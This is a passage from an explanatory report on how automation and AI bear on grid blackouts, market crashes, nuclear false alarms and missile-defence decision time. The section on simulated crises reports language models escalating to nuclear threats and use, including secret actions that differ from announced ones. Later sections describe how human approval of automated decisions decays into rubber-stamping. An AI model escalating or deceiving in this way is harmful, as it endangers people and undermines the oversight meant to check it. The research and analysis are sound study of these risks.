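Each loss of generation made the next more likely. Most of Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A solar plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb 10 at 50 MW and none once it disconnected. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, so plants that disconnected because the voltage was too high pushed it higher still for those that remained. Household solar panels probably added to the problem, although the evidence comes from one manufacturer of their inverters.

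The grid also had little margin for error. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, while Portugal's limit was 420. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the requirements. Some relays disconnected plants instantly, based on voltage measured away from where the plants joined the grid.

Even Europe's system for classifying incidents was designed for slower events. An overvoltage officially counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Spain's voltage spent 16 seconds above 1.1 times its reference value, according to an extract from the final report in a blog post of March 2026, so it did not count.

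### The dispute over responsibility

ENTSO-E left the question of liability to national authorities. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, said that its defence systems had activated as planned but that such systems could not isolate an incident of this kind. It also called its measures against the oscillations highly effective. Strategic Energy reported that Sara Aagesen, the Spanish minister responsible for energy, said some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the legal limit. Aelec, the association of large generating companies, rejected the blame in 2025, arguing that its members' plants had followed the rules and that controlling voltage was Red Eléctrica's job.

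The panel's findings support part of each side's case. Plant owners had set many relays wrongly, and some conventional power stations did not absorb reactive power as required. But Red Eléctrica relied on reactors that people had to switch by hand. The regulations were also weak. The 435-kilovolt limit dated from a 1998 grid code. The rules for conventional plants did not specify how those plants should respond to rapid changes in voltage, and plants that missed their targets faced no financial consequence.

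The blackout also raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy, but the government dismissed them, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel's evidence is mostly about how plants controlled voltage, rather than whether they ran on sunlight or gas. A solar plant, too, can adjust its reactive power in response to voltage if its owner sets it up to do so.

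### How much people could have done

In 2003 an hour passed between the loss of the first major line and the start of the cascade, so better information could have allowed FirstEnergy's operators to act. In 2025 the Iberian grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe only 22 seconds after the disconnection in Granada. Better information would have been almost useless in Spain by 12:33, because nobody could have understood the problem, chosen a response and carried it out in time.

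The Iberian blackout also had a slower phase. In the two hours between the first significant voltage changes and the collapse, operators could have kept more reactors connected or asked more power stations to help control the voltage. They had little reason to think this was urgent, since their calculations showed that the grid met the N-1 rule. But the rule does not cover a rise in voltage that disconnects many plants at once, which can happen. In both blackouts, people had the best chance to help before the grid was visibly in trouble.

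### What an AI tool might have changed

On FirstEnergy's network, correct measurements kept arriving while the alarm log stayed empty. Software that compared the two could have detected the mismatch within minutes, without machine learning. An automatic test alarm every minute would also have worked, and it is easier to check.

A language model might have been more useful for interpreting the phone calls. At least ten warnings reached FirstEnergy between 14:32 and 15:46, but operators rarely told one another what they had heard. A model that transcribed and compared the calls could have flagged that AEP, MISO and the Perry plant were all reporting trouble in the same region. But it might also have wrongly discounted a report from a tree-trimming crew that had seen a line touch a tree, one of the causes of the blackout. The crew named the wrong line, and the control room could see that power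 was still flowing on the line they named.

AI could also have made things worse. An assistant that relied on the alarm log would have reported no problems that afternoon. If MISO had replaced its state estimator with a neural network, it might have lost a useful warning. The conventional program could not find a solution when its model of the grid was wrong, which led MISO's staff to look for the missing line outages. A neural network usually produces an answer whatever the input, so it could have given plausible results based on an outdated model of the grid, unless its designers had added a separate check.

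In Spain, a model that predicted voltage several minutes ahead might have advised operators to connect more reactors before 12:32. But its data would have been poor, because distribution companies could not see the output of small solar installations in real time. Europe had also never had a blackout of this kind to train a model on. Most tools that advise on switching would not have helped, because their linear approximation leaves out such voltage changes.

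An AI system that changed generators' output quickly to follow prices could have added to the instability. ENTSO-E found that rapid changes in output from plants with a fixed share of reactive power sometimes had effects comparable to switching equipment on or off.

Simpler automation looks like the better remedy for the Iberian failure. Equipment could connect reactors automatically at a set voltage, and generators could absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. The panel recommends better voltage control by generators and defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes. ENTSO-E (2026) calls the recommended solutions "already technologically deployable", so grid companies do not have to wait for advances in AI.

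### Why manual control could not replace relays and load shedding

Automatic load shedding, in which relays cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, usually responds to falling frequency. Under the American rules in force in 2003, relays generally began cutting off customers at 59.3 hertz and cut off more at each lower step, for a total of at least 25 to 30 per cent of demand. The last step came just above 57.5 hertz, the frequency at which other relays disconnected generators to prevent damage.

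In 2003, load-shedding relays cut off roughly 25,000 MW of demand, more than two-thirds of it in New York and Ontario. Much of both still blacked out, partly because generators were disconnecting at the same time. Owners had set many of the generators' relays without coordinating them with the load shedding, so some generators shut down when the grid most needed them.

New England did better. It separated from New York, shed about 1,100 MW and kept most of its customers supplied, together with Canada's Maritime Provinces. It also had the advantage of spare generation, because it had been exporting almost 600 MW to New York.

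People could not have done this work by hand, because the north-eastern utilities' standard for manual load shedding allowed operators ten minutes and the whole cascade took seven. Relays also protected generators from damage, so the generators were available to restart the grid afterwards. After the 2025 blackout, operators restored the Portuguese transmission grid by 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish one by 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest.

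Too little automation was part of the problem in both blackouts. Cleveland and Akron had no system to shed load automatically when voltage fell. The Task Force thought such a system might have prevented the cascade if it had cut off 1,500 MW in time. In Spain, automatic switching of the reactors might have slowed the rise in voltage.

Automatic protection works only against the events its designers had in mind. During the 2003 cascade, a protection scheme in New Brunswick shut down 380 MW of generation as if a particular line had failed, although the line was still working. In 2025, Iberian load shedding began as the frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz towards 48, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. It could not stop a collapse that started with high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so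 load shedding may have made the high voltage worse.

### Has AI control caused a blackout?

Neither the Task Force's report nor ENTSO-E's briefing lists AI control among the causes. Investigators may have blamed AI for an outage elsewhere, particularly a smaller one. Even if they never have, that would be weak evidence that AI control is safe. Learned models have had little opportunity to cause a blackout, because people apparently still approve the switching.

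Investigators could also miss the role of AI in an outage. After the 2003 blackout, they got no useful information about the cause from 40 per cent of the generators that shut down during or after the cascade. In 2025 the expert panel had trouble getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. If a learned model had been controlling one of those plants, investigators would have needed the owner to disclose it and to have recorded its inputs and outputs.

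## Can automated systems set off a chain reaction or a conflict?

Automated systems that each worked as designed have set off chain reactions on power grids and in financial markets. No war is known to have started this way, but false warnings of nuclear attack put American forces on alert several times during the Cold War. As far as published accounts show, all these cases involved automation that follows fixed rules. The evidence on general-purpose AI models comes from simulated crises, in which the models play national leaders and do not operate weapons.

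### Solar panels with one shared setting

Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, explains that in 2005 and 2006 Germany began requiring small generators to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. A frequency above Europe's normal 50 hertz is a sign of surplus power, so a solar installation that switches off helps a little. Germany had negligible solar power when the rule began, but about 31,000 MW by 2012.

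By then the rule had become dangerous. According to the German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*, about 9,000 MW of solar power could shut down at once on a sunny day, while Europe's reserves could cover a loss of only 3,000 MW. If a fault left the grid with a surplus of 2,000 MW and the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, the shutdown of all that solar power would turn the surplus into a shortage of 7,000 MW, and the frequency would drop. Germany also had 27,000 MW of plants that would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz.

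The grid's frequency rarely reaches 50.2 hertz. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) found that losing a major export cable raised it by about 0.135 hertz at most, so reaching 50.2 would normally take several problems at once. But in November 2006 the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency in one of them exceeded 50.2 hertz. ENTSO-E concluded that with the solar capacity of 2012, the same split would have caused a total blackout.

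The remedy was to set inverters to switch off at different frequencies, according to *Technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012), a guide to the new rules from the local utility Stadtwerke Flensburg. If the 9,000 MW in the example switched off in nine equal steps, the first two would remove the surplus and the other seven would stay on. The programme covered about 315,000 solar units.

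Engineers found this problem by studying the whole grid, before it caused a blackout. Testing a single inverter would have shown only that it obeyed the rule. Thousands of copies of one machine-learning model could create a similar risk, which would be harder to fix because nobody would have written down the conditions that make them act together.

### Data centres that left the grid together

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of the loss to an interaction between two kinds of automatic protection.

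Equipment on a 230-kilovolt line failed and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line and then kept trying to reconnect it, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Data centres can get through a single dip on batteries, but some are set to switch to backup power after repeated dips, typically three within a minute. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected. It stayed off for hours because staff have to reconnect such sites by hand.

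Each setting makes sense on its own, because trying to reconnect a line often restores it quickly, and repeated dips can be a sign of worse trouble to come. If the relays had waited more than a minute between rounds of attempts, there would never have been three dips within a minute. NERC now advises grid companies to consider sensitive customers when they choose these delays.

A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that after relays correctly disconnected a faulty line in northern Virginia, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand moved to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, with 1,099 MW of demand, to disconnect. The Spanish blackout of 2025 spread in a similar way, but there generators disconnected. According to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), PJM puts the overall drop in Virginia at about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind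 it has experienced. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, without a blackout.

Six days before that event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write binding reliability rules for data centres and other computing loads. The first set is due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the requirements for tolerating voltage dips until 2027. AI's growth makes such events larger by adding data centres, but the equipment that disconnects them follows fixed rules.

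### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of algorithms reacting to one another comes from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official report by the two federal agencies that regulate these markets.

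Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts and soon began reselling them. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

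A simplified model shows how this feedback works. Let b be the number of contracts that other investors trade each minute, s the number that the program sells, and m the number of times each of those contracts changes hands within the minute. Then:

program's sales in the next minute = 0.09 × (b + m × s)

The program's sales settle at about 10 per cent of b if m is 1, and at about 16 per cent if m is 5. If m is above 11, they keep growing, because every contract the program sells causes it to sell more than one contract a minute later.

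| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini's price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
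| About 2:51 | The selling program stops |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near normal prices |

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the pause starts automatically when a chain of waiting orders would move the price too far. During the five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade, which gave buyers time to return. An auction then set a new price.

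The fast traders' software does not seem to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues found that it traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. But these firms and similar short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. There is still some disagreement about the selling program's role. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed orders for immediate sale, but another study found that half of its orders were for immediate sale.

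Pauses in trading also did harm that afternoon. Many firms had software that stopped it after a sharp fall in prices so that staff could check what was happening. When many of them stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers and traded for a cent, while others traded for $100,000. Like the data centres, each firm protected itself in a way that made things worse for everyone else. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

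### Nuclear false alarms

Internal errors in missile warning systems have produced convincing reports of an attack. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile launch. Other command posts received the same information. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. The alert ended after six minutes because satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Radar sites had not detected an attack either.

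The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, reports that the false warning came from software that simulated an attack for a test and somehow entered the live warning display. NORAD could not reproduce exactly how this happened. The usual explanation is instead that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

The next year's false alarms had a simpler cause, a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, ordered crews to start their engines, and did so again on 6 June, when NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause.

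*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how officers recognised that the warning was false. The command posts also received data directly from satellites and a coastal radar, which showed no missiles. The false missile counts followed no plausible pattern of attack and differed from one command post to another. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the alert procedure was already under way.

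NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning and added a display showing what it was sending to others. It also moved software testing to a separate site to prevent a repeat of the 1979 incident, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missiles. By the usual account, the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as false because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more missiles. Ground radars then detected no missiles.

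The political situation made Petrov's decision harder. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike in 1983, and that the KGB had made watching for one its main objective. In 1979, by contrast, American officers doubted a false warning from the start because tension was low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Political context is therefore an unreliable check, because it makes a false warning more believable in a crisis, when a mistake is most dangerous.

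Hart and Goldwater concluded that the 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views are defensible, since nobody came close to ordering a launch but the alerts could have alarmed the Soviet Union. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists later asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start their own, causing a chain reaction, a US defence official could not rule it out.

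### The argument for a "flash war"

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has warned that automated weapons could cause a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a related argument in 2018. ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI* reports Eckersley's concern that failures in software for selecting targets or responding to incoming missiles could lead automated systems to fight each other by accident. The argument has five steps:

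1. Rival states let software respond by itself, because each fears being slower than the other.
2. They keep the software secret, so nobody can test how the two systems would interact.
3. One system misreads an event and fires.
4. The other correctly detects an attack and fires back.
5. By the time leaders understand what happened, both sides have suffered losses and have a reason to continue fighting.

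The comparison with markets is weak at the fourth step. Trading programs share a marketplace and can respond to one another almost instantly. Rival militaries see each other only through sensors, and their missiles and aircraft take minutes or hours to arrive. Political leaders also usually decide whether to retaliate. No wider war followed when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. But an exchange can halt trading and cancel trades, while no equivalent body can pause both sides in a war and undo the damage.

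Golden Dome's planned space-based interceptors make the third step more plausible. Suppose a satellite detects a large rocket rising from China and the software classifies it as a missile aimed at the United States. The rocket could instead be a missile test or a satellite launch. In 1979 the Americans took six minutes to dismiss a false alarm, but the boost phase usually lasts less than five. Waiting for a similar check could mean missing the chance to intercept, but firing without one would remove the protection that worked in 1979 and 1980.

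Even a low error rate could matter. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, NORAD held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, or about 98 a year. If automated interceptors had wrongly fired in one of every thousand such cases, they would have done so about once a decade. Today's sensors are different, so this only roughly indicates how reliable the software would have to be.

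A rival might not believe the firing was an accident. The interceptor would hit its target within minutes of launch, probably over or near the rival's territory. If it destroyed a rocket carrying a satellite in peacetime, an apology and compensation might be enough. In a crisis, the rival could think the United States was trying to destroy its missiles before it could use them, and might prepare to launch the rest. Announcing launches in advance would reduce this risk, but only if the software took the announcements into account.

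A war would still require the rival to respond, and even a highly automated nuclear force might not do so. The National Security Archive describes a Soviet system called Perimeter, which could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders. One mistaken interceptor shot would not meet those conditions. The more plausible danger is a crisis in which frightened leaders make the next decision themselves. This reasoning concerns weapons that are still prototypes, and no actual incident has tested it.

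### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how general-purpose AI models behave when they play leaders in such a crisis. These experiments are relevant to AI that might advise a government, but they show little about how well AI would run a missile defence.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Much newer models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments.

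In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

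| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on only 14 plays per model, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. Those two games are the closest the experiment came to an accidental war, and they suggest that an accident does more damage when a player has already escalated.

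Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. No model made a concession, even when losing. Every game ended with a winner, so the models may have treated the games as contests to win, without the fear that restrains real leaders.

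Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, collected far more data with a simpler design. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation in a crisis, and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing details such as the country the model was advising. Eight models answered each prompt five times by choosing from a fixed list of options. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Most of these answers were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers.

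This rate is much lower than Payne's figures of 64 to 86 per cent, partly because Payne counted whole games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A player with a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would have about a 26 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the models or scenarios, or from facing an opponent who also escalates.

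The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, so an official who asked again could get a different recommendation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The study cannot show whether that was a mistake, because its scenarios have no correct answers. It also did not test human experts on the same questions, so it does not show whether they would choose better.

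### Could a power failure look like an attack?

Missile defences and the grid are linked because radars and command centres need electricity. These sites can use backup generators, with batteries to keep the computers running until the generators start. GAO found in 1981 that NORAD's command centre in Cheyenne Mountain still urgently needed an uninterruptible supply of this kind for its critical computers, although earlier GAO reports had recommended better power there. The centre was still waiting for it in September 1985 (GAO, 1985). These findings are too old to show how today's missile defence sites would cope with a long blackout, and there is little public evidence on this.

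There is also little evidence that a grid failure could be mistaken for an attack. By one often-repeated account, faulty circuits made two nuclear-explosion alarms give false signals during the 1965 blackout in the American Northeast, but the military apparently did not act on them. An outage is more likely to cut off information than to create a false missile track. But losing a radar or a communication line could still worry commanders, because an attacker might try to disable both before launching missiles.

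Grid operators could tell the military which lines had failed, but they might not know why. Engineers took about eight weeks to find the software fault behind FirstEnergy's missing alarms in 2003. In a blackout during a crisis, leaders might have to decide whether it was sabotage long before investigators could find the cause. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and computer networks as hubs that spread failures to other infrastructure, which suggests that communications could fail at the same time.

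A false missile warning during a blackout seems more dangerous than a blackout alone. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed false warnings because working sensors contradicted them. If a blackout had disabled some of those sensors, the officers would have had less evidence that the warnings were false.

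## How much time do people have to intervene?

A person deciding whether to fire at a solid-fuelled missile that is still accelerating would have less than a minute, and sometimes no time at all. On a power grid, a short circuit or a collapse in frequency is over within seconds, but operators often have 15 minutes or more to relieve an overloaded line. Physics sets most of these limits, so they apply to any kind of software. The evidence on how people cope with these limits comes mainly from factories, cockpits and cars, with a little recent work on AI agents.

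### The boost phase, second by second

The boost phase of a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile lasts about three minutes, but a defence cannot use all of it. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) modelled North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds. To protect the whole continental United States, an interceptor has to hit it within 145 seconds of launch. Satellites need about 30 seconds to detect the launch, and software needs another 15 to work out where to aim. That leaves about 100 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight.

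The physicist Frederick Lamb (2026), in *Golden Dome*, allows 45 to 75 seconds for the flight. So:

time to decide = 145 − 45 − (45 to 75) = 25 to 55 seconds

In that time, someone would have to confirm that the rocket is not a satellite launch, a test or a decoy, and that the defence's sensors are working. In 1979, American officers took six minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

The budget varies a great deal with the type of missile:

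| Missile | Latest useful interception | Earliest time to fire | Left for decision and interceptor flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 260 s | 65 s | 195 s |
| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 145 s | 45 s | 100 s |
| Submarine-launched missile | 100 s | 45 s | 55 s |

The last row uses Lamb's figures for a missile fired from Arctic, Atlantic or Pacific waters. If the defence spent 30 seconds assessing it, the interceptor would have 25 seconds to arrive, which Lamb calls "a practical impossibility".

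Lamb chaired the American Physical Society's study and opposes space-based interceptors, so the two sources are not independent. Supporters of the interceptors have been more optimistic about detection. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the physicist Gregory Canavan argued in 2003 that better sensors would let a defence fire 30 seconds after launch. Even then, a person would have only 40 to 70 seconds to decide whether to intercept a Hwasong-18.

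A space-based missile defence can give people more time to decide if it has more interceptors in orbit. An interceptor that leaves later covers less distance, so the defence needs more of them to have one close enough to the target. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles would take about 16,000 interceptors if they fired almost automatically, and 36,000 if people had 30 seconds to decide. For ten liquid-fuelled missiles, the number rises from 4,000 to 5,500. Simple geometry gives similar ratios, because the area an interceptor can cover grows roughly with the square of its flight time. Cutting the flight from 100 to 70 seconds roughly doubles the number needed ((100/70)² is about 2), while cutting it from 195 to 165 seconds adds about 40 per cent.

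Allowing half a minute for human judgement could require 20,000 extra interceptors, so planners have a strong reason not to allow it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute believes that a recent Congressional Budget Office report assumed interceptors would fire about 15 seconds after launch. The institute warns that this would leave "functionally no decision time" and that the system might attack peaceful space launches or research rockets.

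Faster sensors and machine learning could give operators more time to intervene. If software could aim after 15 seconds instead of 45, operators could have the other 30 seconds without any extra interceptors. But the Pentagon could instead fire 30 seconds sooner and buy fewer satellites, and it would have a financial incentive to do so.

### Later phases and shorter flights

The midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, so a person has time to approve each shot. This is how the Ground-based Midcourse Defense already works. But the evidence is worse than in the boost phase because the warhead may be travelling among decoys, and waiting for better data leaves less time to fire again. The terminal phase lasts less than a minute, so the crew has to do most of its thinking before the warhead re-enters the atmosphere.

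Shorter-range attacks leave less time. According to Lamb, the medium-range missiles that Iran has fired at Israel have a range of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres and travel at about 3 kilometres per second, which implies a flight of roughly 6 to 11 minutes. A rocket that travels 70 kilometres at 1 kilometre per second arrives in about 70 seconds. Detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight must all happen in that time, so the crew has only seconds to decide.

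### From milliseconds to hours on the grid

| Event | Time available | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit close to a relay | About 0.08 s | Relay |
| Distant short circuit that other relays have not cleared | 1 to 1.5 s | Relay |
| Fall in frequency to 48 hertz, Iberia, 2025 | About 3 s | Load-shedding relays |
| Line above its normal rating, short-term limit in New York | Up to 15 min | Operators |
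| Line above its normal rating, long-term limit in New York | Up to 4 hours | Operators |

PNNL, an American national laboratory, gives the relay times as 5 cycles and 60 to 90 cycles of the alternating current. Nobody could approve an action in that time, and waiting for approval would let the fault damage equipment or destabilise the grid.

Grid frequency can collapse too quickly for even automatic controls to stop it. Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2200 MW power production loss* (2025) reports that the Iberian frequency reached 48 hertz between 12:33:18 and 12:33:21. European rules require automatic frequency reserves to start within two seconds but give them up to 30 seconds to deliver in full, according to FAU (2025), an early analysis from a German university. The reserves were not designed to respond fast enough to stop this collapse, and human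 operators would have been slower.

An overload can leave people time to intervene because a power line takes time to heat up. *Attachment GG*, from New York's grid operator, NYISO, sets one rating for continuous use and higher ones for emergencies of up to four hours and up to 15 minutes. Using these higher ratings may shorten the equipment's life. In Australia, short-time ratings apply for at least 15 minutes, according to AEMO's *Rating Application Levels*.

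Operators are not allowed to treat this allowance as spare capacity. NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* permits emergency ratings only if operators can bring the flow back to normal within the time limit. German operators need about 45 minutes to choose a new topology by hand, three times New York's 15-minute short-term limit. To rely on such a rating, they would need a plan prepared beforehand or a quicker remedy, such as redispatch. Software that found a safe topology in one minute would leave them 14 minutes to check and implement it. That extra time is a good argument for using AI in the control room.

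But operators may not get the full 15 minutes, because a relay may disconnect an overloaded line sooner, as happened to Ohio's Sammis-Star line in 2003.

### A hundred tracks in a minute

Time also runs short when there are too many decisions. Suppose a battle management system presents 100 tracks in 60 seconds, and three operators divide them equally:

time per decision = 3 × 60 ÷ 100 = 1.8 seconds

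If three operators have one minute to decide on 100 radar tracks, they have 1.8 seconds for each decision. That is enough time to press a button but not to compare a track with an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) reply. If a proper check takes ten seconds, the three can check 18 tracks, and the other 82 either wait or go through unchecked. Checking all 100 within the minute would take 17 operators. The two-person crew that one Golden Dome contractor has proposed would have 1.2 seconds per decision.

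Approval becomes a formality once people have less time per decision than a check takes. The log would still show 100 human approvals, although in practice the software had made the decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many.

Even without a deadline, habit can lead operators to approve actions without checking them properly. Mikey Dickerson, writing in Military Times, recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with obscure error messages, and operators learned to press "P" to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal, and in one case the operator restarted the machine several times during the accident. The Therac-25's software followed fixed rules, but *Looks Fine to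 Me* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents, whose users may keep approving actions while giving them only superficial attention.

Operators can still have a meaningful veto in the same 60 seconds if they have fewer decisions to review. If the software flagged five doubtful tracks, the three operators would have 36 seconds for each. This fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification, because nobody checks the tracks it hasn't flagged. Alternatively, all three operators could spend the full minute checking whether the attack is real, each using a different sensor. Officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in a similar way.

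The veto must also take effect in time. On the Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed before anyone ordered the ship to stop firing.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people often do badly when they have to take over from a machine in an emergency. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. Taking over when something has already gone wrong requires more skill than usual, but skill fades without use, and the operator has spent months watching the machine do the work.

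People also lose track of the current situation. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't get this preparation, which would take at least as long as the 15 minutes New York allows for a short-term overload.

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that alarms have to do the monitoring, and asked who would notice if the alarms failed. When FirstEnergy's alarms failed in 2003, nobody there noticed for more than an hour.

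When the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". One remedy she considered is to make the computer decide at a pace and by methods that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient, but there is no time for that in a missile's boost phase.

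Bainbridge's paper is short and reasons mostly from a few earlier studies of conventional automation, but later research supports parts of it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study of airline pilots which found that cockpit automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to general-purpose AI and claims that "oversight degrades the overseer".

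Lack of practice is probably a worse problem in missile defence than on the grid. Grid operators handle outages and redispatch in their normal work, while missile crews practise on simulators. If AI took over routine redispatch, grid operators would lose some of that practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She also argued that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. Golden Dome's managers hope that autonomy will reduce staffing costs, but if Bainbridge is right, they should expect to spend part of the saving on training.

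People can still be useful in an emergency. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that variability in how people act is indispensable as well as a source of error. Stanislav Petrov, for example, relied on his own judgement about what a real attack would look like when he reported a Soviet system's missile warning as false in 1983.

### How quickly people take back control

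The most detailed measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. One earlier analysis of 520 cases found mean takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Another, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, found an average of about 1.1 seconds. These times end at the driver's first deliberate action, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down, even if that action is wrong.

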